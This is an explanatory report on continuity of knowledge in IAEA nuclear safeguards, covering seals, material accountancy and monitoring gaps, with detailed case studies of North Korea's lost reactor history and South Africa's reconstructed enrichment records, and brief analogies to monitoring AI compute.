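# Continuity of Knowledge: What Is Lost When Monitoring Stops, from Nuclear Safeguards to AI Compute

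## What continuity of knowledge means and why a later inspection may not restore it

Continuity of knowledge is a term from nuclear safeguards, the inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that governments keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. It means an unbroken, tamper-evident record showing that what inspectors verified earlier has not changed without their knowing. In the simplest case, inspectors measure the uranium in a storeroom, seal the door and leave a camera running. If the seal and the recordings are intact when they return, the earlier measurement still holds and they don't need to repeat it.

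A monitoring gap is a period in which inspectors had neither access nor trustworthy recorded data. Sometimes a new measurement fully restores their knowledge. In other cases, inspectors can regain full access and measure everything in the building, but still be unable to determine what it produced while they were away. The outcome depends mostly on what kind of thing they were monitoring. Nuclear inspectors have long faced this problem. It also arises for missiles under arms-control treaties, and would arise for AI chips if governments agreed to count them.

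### Accounts first, seals and cameras second

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Each state concludes a safeguards agreement and sends the IAEA an initial report on that material, which the IAEA uses to build an inventory. Once inspectors have verified the inventory, it becomes the baseline against which they judge every later change.

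The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), which defines the Agency's terms but has no legal force, explains the rest of the method. The core of the method is material accountancy, which means keeping and checking a balance of opening stock, additions, removals and closing stock. A plant operator divides the site into areas, measures the material that crosses each area's boundary, and periodically takes a physical inventory of the material inside. Inspectors then check the books, count items, weigh containers and send samples to a laboratory.

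Containment and surveillance is the term for seals, cameras, sensors and the structures they protect. These measures cover the time between inspectors' visits, and they save money because inspectors who trust a seal can skip a remeasurement. In the glossary, they support accountancy, which is the fundamental measure. When IAEA (2014) explained to its member governments how it would tailor inspections to individual states, it said that accountancy, verified in the field, would stay at the core.

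Although continuity plays a supporting role, *A New Look at Continuity of Knowledge* (Blair, Baldwin and colleagues, 2012) counts it among the IAEA's fundamental measures and expects the Agency to rely on it more as nuclear power spreads to new countries. The glossary uses the phrase in its definitions of containment, surveillance and seals but has no entry for it. *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal* (Finch, Chernikova and colleagues) defines it as uninterrupted and authentic data that give the IAEA enough insight to conclude that nobody is diverting nuclear material from peaceful purposes. The paper treats continuity as an outcome that inspectors must first attain and then maintain, so a camera that starts recording before anyone has measured a room's contents maintains very little knowledge of them.

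Continuity also comes in degrees. *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions* (2014) bases confidence in the record on factors such as the time since the last measurement, the authentication of the data and past experience of how the equipment fails. A seal that has a known weakness and has been on a door for five years supports a weaker conclusion than a measurement from last week, even if both look fine at inspection.

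### What a seal proves

A safeguards seal typically closes a loop of wire or optical fiber around the opening of a container. Passive seals have no electronics. Each has its own number and markings, and inspectors check it on site or take it back to headquarters. Active seals contain a battery-powered circuit that continuously monitors the loop and logs every opening and closing.

An intact seal shows only that nobody has opened the container at the sealed point since the inspector closed it. To establish even that, inspectors must examine the seal, how it is attached, and the whole container around the material, since a thief could leave the seal alone and cut through the back wall. Seals leave evidence that someone went in but, as Finch and colleagues point out, they do not keep anyone out.

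A seal also doesn't measure what is inside a container. If an inspector measured 40 kg before sealing the container, an intact seal supports a figure of 40 kg today. Without that measurement, the quantity remains unknown. The IAEA sometimes seals unverified material anyway, to "freeze" it until an inspector can measure it.

The IAEA glossary notes that an anomaly such as a broken seal or a stopped camera does not necessarily indicate that material is missing. Someone may have snapped the seal by accident or cut it in an emergency, and the camera may have lost power. The final remedy, according to the glossary, is to verify the material itself. For a doubtful seal, that means opening the container and measuring what is inside, which works only if a measurement exists that would settle the doubt.

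### The balance and its errors

Accountants of nuclear material condense the state of a plant into one figure, material unaccounted for, or MUF. It is the difference between the stock the books predict and the stock physically measured:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Where all the material is in countable items, such as the fuel assemblies of most reactors, MUF should be zero. Any other figure points to a problem, perhaps a clerical mistake, that someone has to investigate. In plants that handle powders, liquids and gases, some MUF is normal because material sticks to pipes, scales drift and samples vary. MUF can even be negative, which means the plant seems to have gained material.

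The IAEA publishes the measurement uncertainty it expects for each type of plant when an operator closes a material balance. As a relative standard deviation, it is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.3% for making uranium fuel, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for a waste store. Even a small percentage is a concern when the flow is large. If 800 kg of plutonium passes through a reprocessing plant in one balance period, a 1% uncertainty is 8 kg.

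The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for losses in manufacture, so it is larger than the amount that ends up in a device. The significant quantity is 25 kg of contained U-235 for highly enriched uranium (HEU, uranium that is at least 20% the isotope U-235) and 75 kg of contained U-235 for less enriched uranium.

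Suppose that measurement errors at the 800 kg plant follow a normal distribution, and that inspectors raise an alarm when MUF exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, a threshold that an honest operator would cross by chance in 5% of balance periods. If somebody removes one significant quantity, 8 kg, the alarm sounds only about 26% of the time. The chance of an alarm reaches 95% only when the removal is roughly 26 kg. The glossary calls hiding a theft in this noise "diversion into MUF", a tactic that requires no forged records. Cameras and seals matter at such a plant even when the accounts are in good order, because they can catch a removal too small to stand out in the balance.

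Time matters as well as quantity. The IAEA estimates how long a state with every facility ready would need to turn each material into finished metal weapon components: 7 to 10 days from plutonium or HEU metal, 1 to 3 weeks from oxides and other compounds, 1 to 3 months from spent reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months from low-enriched uranium. These conversion times determine how quickly inspectors need to detect a diversion. For the plutonium in spent fuel, according to Argonne National Laboratory, a U.S. research center, the goal is to detect the diversion of 8 kg within three months. For low-enriched fuel, which needs further enrichment, the goal is detection within a year. Separated plutonium and HEU metal leave the least time for detection, because a two-week gap in monitoring is already longer than the estimated conversion time.

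The IAEA does not always meet its goals, even without a crisis. In 2000, it met its quantity goal at 88% of the 276 facilities that held plutonium, highly enriched uranium or other material of direct use in weapons, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute (FDD, 2017).

### A closed store and a working plant

Two invented cases show how a gap in monitoring affects the balance. In the first, a locked store holds HEU containing 100 kg of U-235. The cameras fail for a year. When inspectors return, they find a broken seal, measure all the material and get 100 kg of U-235.

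The inspectors have recovered the knowledge they lost. A store does not produce uranium, so additions were zero, and any loss would have lowered the closing figure. A measurement error of half a percent leaves half a kilogram in doubt, as it did before the cameras failed. The result could be wrong if the operator replaced real items with dummies or borrowed 100 kg from another site for the inspection. The IAEA lists both as known concealment methods. Inspectors can address the first by measuring the contents of items as well as counting them, and the second by visiting several sites at the same time. They still cannot tell whether the material spent a month elsewhere and came back, but for most purposes this matters little, because uranium used in a weapon would be missing from the store.

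The second case is a working plant that also starts with 100 kg. Its equipment could have made anything from 0 to 5 kg a month, depending on how hard the operator ran it. The gap again lasts twelve months, and when inspectors return they find 110 kg.

The operator declares that the plant made 10 kg and shipped none, so the balance is (100 + 10 − 0) − 110 = 0. But the inspectors did not see the material being produced, and the plant could have made as much as 60 kg. If it made 60 kg and somebody took 50 kg away, the inspectors would find the same 110 kg and could receive the same declaration. They know from the extra material in front of them only that the plant made at least 10 kg. Between 0 and 50 kg may therefore be missing, and 50 kg is two significant quantities of HEU.

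A perfect scale would let the inspectors measure the closing stock exactly, but the range would still run from 0 to 50 kg, because the uncertainty is in the additions and removals, which nobody can weigh any longer. The range also widens with every month of absence. If the inspectors had come back after *n* months and found exactly 100 kg, up to 5*n* kg could be missing, an amount that would reach a significant quantity of HEU in the fifth month.

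Inspectors can also narrow the range by looking at the plant's feed supply. If the plant had feed for only 30 kg of product when the gap began, and no more arrived, then it made at most 30 kg and no more than 20 kg can be missing. But this limit holds only if somebody can vouch for the feed deliveries over the same twelve months.

### Correct is not the same as complete

The operator's figure of 110 kg on site is correct but may not be complete. In safeguards law, a declaration is correct if the declared items are as declared, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Argonne National Laboratory ties correctness to the assurance that nobody has diverted declared material, and completeness to the assurance that no undeclared material or activities exist. According to IAEA (2013), the Agency has both the right and the obligation to check correctness and completeness under comprehensive safeguards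 agreements, which cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear material.

For a long time the Agency was much better at verifying that states' declarations were correct than that they were complete. In an article in its *Bulletin*, the IAEA judged that accountancy had proved reliable for declared material and facilities, but that the system it had developed through the early 1990s had limited means of testing completeness. The discovery of Iraq's clandestine weapons program exposed this weakness. In 1995, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2021), the Agency's governing board reaffirmed that safeguards agreements should provide for verifying both correctness and completeness, and in 1997 it approved a model additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

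A monitoring gap reopens this weakness at a site where inspectors had closed it. Before the gap, their measurements covered all the working plant's output. Afterwards, they can still confirm that the declaration is correct by weighing what is there, but to confirm that it is complete, they would have to search the whole country for up to 50 kg that may be missing.

### Four classes of object

The relevant difference between the store and the plant is whether the quantity can grow or move on while nobody is looking. Extending that distinction beyond these two examples gives four classes of object. The IAEA did not devise this classification, but it follows from the Agency's balance equation.

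A gap in monitoring is easier to repair for **static items**, which do not increase in number while stored. These include fuel assemblies, sealed drums and, at least in principle, AI chips with serial numbers. Remeasurement can repair the gap if the baseline listed each item individually and if inspectors can still reach the items and tell genuine ones from substitutes.

The last condition fails for buried spent fuel, and the amounts involved are large. Using the IAEA's figures for 2011, Argonne National Laboratory put the plutonium in safeguarded reactor cores and spent fuel at 136,744 significant quantities, over three-quarters of all safeguarded material by that measure. Countries that do not reprocess this fuel generally prefer to bury it deep underground. According to Finch and colleagues, workers at an encapsulation plant first load the fuel assemblies into metal disposal canisters,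 after which inspectors can no longer see the assemblies. The canisters travel in shielded casks to the repository and may wait in a buffer store before going underground. Once the operator has closed the repository, it is no longer feasible to repeat the final measurement.

Everything inspectors know about that fuel then depends on the record, which must be unbroken from the last measurement to the closing of the tunnels and reliable enough to use indefinitely. Finch and colleagues call this degree of reliance unprecedented, and the practical details support them. The operator's staff, rather than inspectors, would almost certainly have to attach and remove the seals on the transport casks, possibly every day. Engraving a number on the outside of a canister could start corrosion, so engineers are developing alternatives such as marks on the inner surface of the lid that can be read by ultrasound.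 Weight and temperature are poor ways to identify a canister because the operator will probably load most canisters to be nearly alike. After closure, the "container" is a body of rock with no sharp edges and no door to seal, so the state must declare a zone where nobody may dig, and the IAEA must monitor it.

If a camera fails on this route, someone can still open the canister and look, with considerable effort, until it is closed for good. After that, the lost knowledge cannot be recovered. The obvious response is to check the record before each irreversible step, and the IAEA glossary describes a system built for this. It compares sensor data with the operator's declarations in near real time and clears the next step, such as welding a canister shut, only when the two agree. For fuel that is hard to measure again, the IAEA also normally applies two containment and surveillance measures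 together, so that the failure of one does not break the record.

For **flowing material**, as at the working plant, remeasurement only partly repairs a gap. A new inventory establishes the closing stock and a minimum for production. It also gives inspectors a fresh baseline, so later accounts can be as good as those before the gap, and the doubt stops growing. But it cannot narrow the existing range of uncertainty. Ten more years of perfect inspections at the invented plant would still leave 0 to 50 kg in doubt for the year of the gap, unless evidence turned up about what the plant had done.

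When monitoring lapses on **equipment that makes more equipment**, the doubt can keep growing after the inspectors return. Suppose an unmonitored workshop could have built up to ten machines a month, each able to make 0.1 kg of product a month at a site unknown to the inspectors. After a year, up to 120 unseen machines may exist. If they went into service steadily as the workshop finished them, and had enough feed, they could have made about 72 kg. After two years the figures are 240 machines and 288 kg, so doubling the gap doubles the possible machines and quadruples the possible product. Even if inspectors return to the workshop after one year and see everything that happens there from then on, the 120 machines, if they exist, can keep producing up to 12 kg a month at the unknown site.

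Counting the machines on the factory floor gives only a minimum for how many exist. To establish the total, inspectors would have to find every machine or get convincing evidence that no uncounted ones exist. This is why the lost records of Iran's centrifuge production since 2021 have been so troublesome.

Inspectors cannot remeasure past events. In the glossary's example of facility misuse, an operator places undeclared uranium targets in a safeguarded reactor, irradiates them to make plutonium and removes them. A later count of the declared fuel might match the declaration exactly. An instrument recording the reactor's heat output at the time could have revealed the operation, but one installed the following year would record only the output from then on.

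But events leave traces, which can partly stand in for a record. Inspectors wipe surfaces with uncontaminated cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in particles a few thousandths of a millimeter across, which can reveal what kind of material people once handled in a room. Good samples can disprove a false declaration. They are much less useful for determining amounts, because a particle of plutonium on a workbench may show that someone worked with plutonium there, but not whether they separated ten grams or eight kilograms.

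## North Korea: a reactor history lost in 1994

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 and started a small reactor at Yongbyon, about 100 km north of Pyongyang, the following year. The treaty gave it 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but it took more than six years, until April 1992 (Fischer, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, 1997, in a history published by the IAEA). The inspectors who arrived that May had to establish a baseline for a reactor that had already run for six years without inspections.

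The reactor uses natural uranium fuel in a graphite core and produces 20 to 30 megawatts of heat. When uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium within days. To get at the plutonium, operators must unload the fuel rods and dissolve them in a reprocessing plant. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, gives a formula for the yearly output of such a reactor in kilograms:

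plutonium = heat output in megawatts × average share of full power × 365 × 0.0009

At 25 megawatts and 80% of full power, probably the most this reactor could sustain, the result is 6.6 kg a year.

### Ninety grams of plutonium

In its initial report of May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. The amount was about 90 grams, far too little for a bomb.

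Inspectors took samples at the reprocessing plant, and three results contradicted the declaration. First, smears from the glove boxes where workers handled purified plutonium pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. One plutonium isotope decays into americium-241, so the amount of americium in a smear indicates how long ago the plutonium was purified. Second, the plutonium in the waste had a different isotopic mix from the plutonium North Korea presented as the product, which implied that other rods had gone through the plant. Third, the isotopes pointed to more heavily irradiated fuel than North Korea had described.

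North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the fuel had burned. According to Albright, some U.S. and IAEA officials thought these explanations could account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not the glove-box measurements. The IAEA concluded that undeclared plutonium might exist, but it could not determine the amount from the samples. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) says it could be "grams or kilograms".

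Reprocessing waste might have narrowed that down. U.S. satellite images showed two apparent waste sites near the plant, both disguised. One was under landscaped earth, and the other was in the lower story of a building with soil banked against it. In February 1993, the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both sites, its first attempt to use that power at an undeclared location. North Korea refused, while South Africa was opening its records in those years. North Korea said the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear program, and it objected to the IAEA's use of another country's intelligence. On 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

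There was also a smaller gap in monitoring at the reprocessing plant, where cameras stopped at times between February 1993 and March 1994 and inspectors later found broken seals. They recovered some of the missing information by taking new samples and mapping the plant's gamma radiation. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994), the results available by September 1994 gave no indication that anyone had reprocessed recently irradiated fuel.

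### What the fuel rods could have shown

The larger question was whether North Korea had replaced much of the core in 1989, when the reactor was shut down for about 70 days. If it had, it could have extracted kilograms of plutonium from the old fuel. North Korea maintained that the original core was still in place, apart from the damaged rods. No outsider had recorded a discharge, so inspectors had to look for traces of one. An AI training run might also take place without any outsider recording it.

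The rods carried such traces. Fission leaves radioactive fragments in the fuel, including cesium-137, whose gamma rays a detector can measure from outside the rod. The amount of cesium gives a good estimate of the rod's burn-up, the energy it has released per tonne of fuel.

The core's average burn-up would not have shown whether the original fuel had been replaced. Christensen, Huber and Jaffke (2013), in *Antineutrino reactor safeguards*, modeled two histories, one with the original core still in place and one with a complete replacement in 1989. Both reach an average burn-up of about 650 megawatt-days per tonne by 1994, or some 32,000 megawatt-days for 50 tonnes of fuel. To reach that total, the original core would have had to average about 11 megawatts over eight years, and a replacement core about 18 megawatts over five. The reactor could have run at either average power. According to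 Albright, U.S. intelligence did not know precisely how hard it had run in its early years.

The IAEA needed to map burn-up inside the core. The reactor held about 7,700 rods, stacked up to ten high in 812 vertical channels, and inspectors wanted to sample roughly 300 from chosen positions. Rods near the center burn several times faster than those near the edge, so the inspectors had to know where each rod had been.

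If North Korea's declaration was true, the map would have had a limited number of abrupt dips, where replacements for damaged rods had spent only five years in the reactor beside rods that had spent eight. If North Korea had replaced a larger part of the core, the map would have had dips at many more positions. A complete replacement would have left no dips, because every rod would have been the same age.

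This evidence disappears when the rods are mixed. Suppose a central rod gains 100 units of burn-up a year and one farther out gains 60. After eight years, the original central rod has 800 units and the original outer rod has 480. A replacement that went into the center in 1989 has 500. Inspectors can identify it in the core because the rods beside it have 800, but in a storage pond it looks much like thousands of original outer rods.

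The smallest discharge the method could have exposed is hard to determine. Christensen and colleagues found little published on this, so they interviewed people who had worked on the problem. One expert expected errors below 5% in the burn-up estimate for each rod, given good calibration data, but no interviewee would say how precisely the method could then estimate the plutonium removed.

Starting to monitor the reactor in 1992 could not have filled the gap. Christensen and colleagues also modeled a detector outside the building that would measure antineutrinos, particles that pass through any shielding and whose emission depends on the reactor's power and fuel. If the detector had run since start-up, it could have determined the amount of plutonium in the first core to within about 2 kg (one standard deviation). If the IAEA had installed it at the first inspection, it could not have distinguished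 the two histories, because by then both led to the same power and burn-up.

### The unloading

In February 1993, the IAEA told North Korea that when it unloaded the reactor core, inspectors would need to select certain fuel rods, separate them and secure them for later measurement. On 19 April 1994, North Korea announced that it would refuel soon. On 12 May, it said that it had already begun.

Inspectors went to Yongbyon, but talks on 25–27 May ended without agreement. By then almost half the fuel was out of the reactor. The Los Angeles Times (1994) quoted a European envoy as saying that the IAEA had about five days to reach a deal. North Korea had said that unloading would take two months, but Albright reports that it finished in less than one by adding a second unloading machine and working around the clock. The UN Security Council urged North Korea to preserve the possibility of measuring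 the fuel. The IAEA proposed three ways to do this and found no technical or safety reason against any of them, but North Korea accepted none. On 2 June the IAEA declared the opportunity lost, and it later called the situation "irreversible".

Almost all the rods were now in a pond that the IAEA was watching. Inspectors could be reasonably confident that nobody had diverted any of the discharged fuel. They could keep an accurate account of the rods from then on, but they could no longer tell where in the core each rod had been.

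### North Korea's reasons

North Korea argued that suspending its withdrawal from the treaty had given it a "unique status", under which it owed the IAEA only "continuity of safeguards". It said this covered cameras, seals and the presence of inspectors, but not the selection of fuel rods, which it considered an ordinary inspection activity that would have to wait for a political settlement with the United States. The IAEA answered that the safeguards agreement still applied in full because the withdrawal was unfinished, and that cameras and seals could not maintain continuity without the other inspection work. North Korea later called the 1992 inconsistencies "a deliberate fabrication" in a memorandum that the United Nations circulated in 1995.

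North Korea also denied that it had destroyed the evidence. The IAEA's *Communications Dated 27 and 28 May 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994) describes North Korea's alternative method. Operators would put 40 rods from four neighboring channels into each basket and record where the basket went. Inspectors could later measure gamma rays at both ends of each rod, calculate the neutron distribution along the channels, and work out where each rod had been in the reactor. *Letter dated 6 June 1994 from the Permanent Representative* (Pak, 1994), a protest from the head of North Korea's atomic energy department, added that inspectors were confirming the basket records every day.

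The IAEA objected, as quoted in Pak's letter, that the operators' records could not be verified and that nobody could reconstruct the arrangement of the core. The method is also partly circular. It assigns a rod to a position partly because its burn-up fits what a calculation predicts there, but the inspectors were looking for rods whose burn-up did not fit. A replacement rod from the middle of a channel could be assigned to the end of one, where its low burn-up would be normal. Inspectors had also missed the start of the unloading, so they would have had to rely on the operators' word for the first baskets.

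### How much plutonium this left open

The estimates differ mainly in how much fuel North Korea could have unloaded in 1989 and how heavily irradiated that fuel was.

| Assumption about 1989 | Plutonium in the fuel removed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged rods only, as declared | 0.13 kg, of which North Korea recovered about 0.09 kg | Albright |
| Half the core, with the burn-up implied by the IAEA's samples | 7 kg | Albright |
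| The whole core, with a lower average burn-up | 8.8 kg | Christensen and colleagues |
| The whole core, with the burn-up implied by the samples | 14 kg | Albright |

The 14 kg figure is probably too high. It was calculated as if every rod in the core had the same burn-up as the fuel that North Korea reprocessed, but operators who unload only part of a core usually take the most irradiated fuel first. A U.S. official told Albright that if North Korea did the same, the average burn-up for the whole core would have been about a third lower, which gives roughly 10 kg. Allowing for losses in separation, Albright put the amount that North Korea might already have separated at 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. He also estimated that the rods in the pond contained another 25 kg, give or take 8.

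### A freeze, then more breaks

The United States and North Korea defused the crisis in October 1994 with the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium program under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and the promise of two modern power reactors. It did not have to account for its past plutonium production until a significant portion of the reactor project was complete, which observers expected to take at least five to seven years. In Fischer's reading, the United States decided that it could accept uncertainty about the plutonium North Korea had already separated, but not further separation.

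The freeze lasted about eight years, and the plutonium stayed in the pond. In December 2002, as the deal collapsed in a dispute over uranium enrichment, North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next month, restarted the reactor and reprocessed the 1994 rods. Reprocessing put the plutonium beyond monitoring and destroyed the rods, so nobody could measure them anymore.

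Inspectors returned in July 2007 to monitor a shutdown at Yongbyon. They could confirm that the facilities were idle, but two production campaigns and a nuclear test had taken place while they were away. *Verifying North Korea’s Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology* (de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, 2021) estimates that those campaigns produced about 25 kg of plutonium, plus or minus about 4 kg.

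In 2008, North Korea gave U.S. officials about 18,000 pages of operating records going back to 1986 and declared that it had about 30 kg of plutonium. The declaration left out uranium enrichment. The records came from the operator whose earlier declaration was in dispute, and North Korea would not agree to the sampling that could have tested them. The 30 kg figure is weak evidence of a full discharge in 1989, though Christensen and colleagues suggest that it supports one. By mid-2008, North Korea had reprocessed the cores it unloaded in 1994 and 2005. On de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt's figures, the plutonium from those cores would have come to about 27 kg after processing losses and the 2006 test. A full discharge in 1989 would raise that to about 32 kg. Each estimate is uncertain by at least 3 kg, so the declaration could fit either history.

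Talks on verification failed that December, and North Korea expelled the inspectors again in April 2009. None have returned. Analysts now rely largely on satellite images, which can indicate when a reactor is running but give only a rough idea of its power level. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt therefore give a range for plutonium output in the production campaigns since 2003. The low estimate assumes the reactor ran at 20 megawatts and 70% capacity. The high estimate assumes 25 megawatts and 80% capacity, which produces over 40% more plutonium.

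They estimate that North Korea produced a total of 77 ± 9.9 kg through 2020. After subtracting losses and 22 kg for nuclear tests, they estimate a stockpile of 40.4 ± 8 kg, or 45.7 ± 9.5 kg if North Korea discharged a full core in 1989. They cite a slightly lower estimate of 36.5 ± 11.5 kg by Siegfried Hecker, an American nuclear scientist who has visited Yongbyon. Together, these estimates range from 25 to 55 kg, or about three to seven significant quantities.

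These figures stop at 2020. A light-water reactor started at Yongbyon in October 2023, and *Modeling Plutonium Production in the Experimental Light Water Reactor of North Korea* (Gustavsson, Andersson and colleagues, 2025) examines the concern that it could make plutonium for warheads. ExchangeMonitor (2026), a trade publication, reported that the IAEA had identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. The IAEA found the plant by comparing satellite images with photographs released by North Korean state media.

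### Whether 1989 still matters

The lost history now matters much less for estimating the size of the arsenal. In 1994, it could have been the difference between no bomb and one or two. By 2020, a discharge in 1989 would have added only about 5 kg of plutonium to the estimated stockpile, which is less than the uncertainty from other causes and no more than the old reactor can make in a year of ordinary operation. Uranium enrichment has made the lost history less important still. In 38 North's *Estimating North Korea’s Nuclear Stockpiles* (2021), Hecker considered 20 to 60 weapons possible and 45 most likely, and rejected estimates of up to 90 as much too high. At 5 kg per weapon, 40 kg of plutonium would make eight, so most of the 45 would have to depend on highly enriched uranium.

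The missing history would matter more in a disarmament agreement, because inspectors would have to establish that North Korea had not kept back five kilograms of plutonium, which is enough for a weapon. That amount has not shrunk with time, but it looks small today because later production, most of it also unmonitored, has added larger uncertainties.

Some physical evidence probably survives. The reactor's graphite contains traces of elements such as boron and titanium, whose isotopes change as they absorb neutrons. Because the graphite stays in place when operators change the fuel, samples from a few hundred points could show how much plutonium the reactor has made in its lifetime. A test at a British reactor was accurate to between 1% and 5%, which would be an error of roughly 1 to 4 kg on 77 kg. The lifetime total could not show what happened in 1989, because the output of the later campaigns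 is too uncertain to subtract. It may still be enough to check a declared stockpile.

Reprocessing waste might help with the dates. In *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis*, Jung, Bosse and Göttsche (2025) simulated a tank containing waste from either five or six cores, the sixth being a full discharge in 1989. A statistical comparison based on eight isotope ratios favored the correct number in both cases. They assumed that all the waste was in one tank and that North Korea always discharged complete cores. The method still needs testing on waste from a reactor whose history is known. Inspectors would also need access to the waste, which North Korea refused in 1993.

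## South Africa: an unmonitored program reconstructed from its records

South Africa, like North Korea, had years of unmonitored production before it came under full safeguards. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991, and its safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September. Until then, the IAEA had inspected only the Safari-1 research reactor, a laboratory at the same site and the Koeberg nuclear power station. It had never monitored the pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria, which made HEU, with interruptions, from January 1978 to November 1989.

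Some of that HEU had gone into weapons. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), South Africa had completed six nuclear devices and made the HEU core of a seventh by the time President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled in February 1990. Workers melted the HEU down and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), the state body that ran the enrichment plants. The last of it arrived on 6 September 1991, ten days before safeguards began. De Klerk did not tell parliament about the weapons until 24 March 1993. Stumpf (1995), who headed the AEC, points out that the treaty applies only from the date a state joins, so South Africa had no obligation to reveal a program it had already ended.

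### The plant's own records

South Africa submitted its initial report on 30 October 1991, and inspectors began checking it in November. They could test its correctness by measuring the enriched uranium in the vault. But the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of its member states, had also asked them to check its completeness, and measuring that uranium could not show whether the plant had made more. *Nuclear verification in South Africa*, an account of the inspections by three IAEA officials in the Agency's *Bulletin* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), reports that the country's fuel cycle was so extensive that the work took a great deal of staff time, and that the team depended on the South African authorities for access to closed plants and old operating records.

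The AEC first offered the operating records of the pilot plant. The team considered these insufficient, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). It asked for and received the plant's accounts, its electricity consumption since 1980, the records of a second enrichment plant, a history of nuclear material flows that included imports, and the AEC's yearly MUF figures. The safeguards agreement required operators to keep records for only five years, but many of these records went back to the mid-1970s.

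The records came from the party under investigation, so the team also tested whether they were genuine. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recorded conversations from PNNL, a U.S. national laboratory, former inspectors recall giving samples of the documents to the FBI and to agencies in other countries. The agencies dated the ink and other features, and their results agreed with one another and with the dates on the documents. One inspector then helped recreate 15 years of plant operation with hand calculators. The inspector came to recognize individual record-keepers' quirks and didn't think anyone could have faked them.

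The records were also useful because there were several kinds. Feed and product registers recorded what went into the plant and what came out. Other logs showed which parts of the plant were running and how much electricity they used, and the plants that turned HEU into metal and fuel kept accounts of what they received. To hide a few months of production, a forger would have had to alter all of these so that they still agreed. The team checked a random selection of the records for consistency and looked closely at periods when output had changed.

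There were several such periods. In August 1979 the uranium gas reacted with the hydrogen that carried it through the plant, and HEU production did not resume until July 1981. For about six months in 1986, the plant made low-enriched fuel for Koeberg instead. South Africa could have concealed HEU production by falsely claiming that the plant was idle or making something else, so inspectors needed evidence of what the plant was doing in those periods.

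### More U-235 in the leftovers than in the product

An enrichment plant splits natural uranium, which is 0.711% U-235, into a small enriched stream and a much larger depleted one, known as tails. Inspectors can therefore calculate how much U-235 should be in the HEU:

U-235 in HEU = U-235 in feed − U-235 in low-enriched product − U-235 in tails − losses

In September 1992, the IAEA reported an "apparent discrepancy" in the U-235 balance at each of the two enrichment plants, but did not publish the size of either. It suggested that the plants' accounting might be the cause, because operators had measured the HEU carefully but had no formal program for controlling measurements of the depleted uranium, which they considered almost worthless. The depleted uranium was in several hundred cylinders, each filled in layers, and its U-235 content had varied between 0.2% and 0.6% over the years.

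*Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) shows how much this mattered. The AEC estimated that the tails averaged 0.456% U-235, with a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points. Cochran, who worked at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, learned from other sources that there were 370,643 kg of tails. They would have contained about 1,690 kg of U-235, well over twice the amount in the HEU. One standard deviation is 370,643 × 0.00071, or 263 kg. Two are 526 kg, the uncertainty the AEC itself announced, which equals 21 significant quantities.

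In July 1993, Stumpf said that the 526 kg uncertainty was more than five times the pilot plant's "actual discrepancy". Cochran inferred that the discrepancy was less than 105 kg of U-235. He thought it was probably more than 88 kg, since Stumpf would otherwise have said six times, but conceded that it could be smaller. He also inferred that there was less HEU on hand than the calculation predicted. By his figures, the shortfall was enough for about two weapons of South Africa's design.

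A shortfall of 100 kg would disappear if the tails averaged about 0.48% U-235 instead of 0.456%, and would double if they averaged 0.43%. Both values are well within one standard deviation of the AEC's estimate. With this much uncertainty, the material balance could provide only weak evidence of whether any U-235 was missing, even if it had balanced perfectly. Cochran argued that a better measurement of the tails could as easily increase the discrepancy as reduce it, and that only South Africa knew whether the missing U-235 was in the tails or hidden elsewhere.

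### The judgment of September 1993

Team members visited four more times in the year after the first report. They reviewed particular periods of operation and shutdown with AEC staff, who also supplied technical reports on peculiarities of the process, such as chemical losses of uranium inside the plant. The IAEA said these clarifications substantially reduced the pilot plant's discrepancy. Allowing for normal uncertainties in historical data, the agency found it "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium leaving the plant was consistent with the feed.

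The team also used the plant's operating records and technical data to estimate how much HEU it could have produced. In the invented example of a working plant, inspectors knew only that it could have made up to 5 kg a month. In South Africa, the records showed when the stages had run and how well, so the team could base its estimate on the plant's actual history instead of a theoretical maximum. They judged that the plant's capacity was consistent with the amount of HEU South Africa had declared. This assessment did not rely mainly on the contents of the tails cylinders, so it was a partly separate check on the balance.

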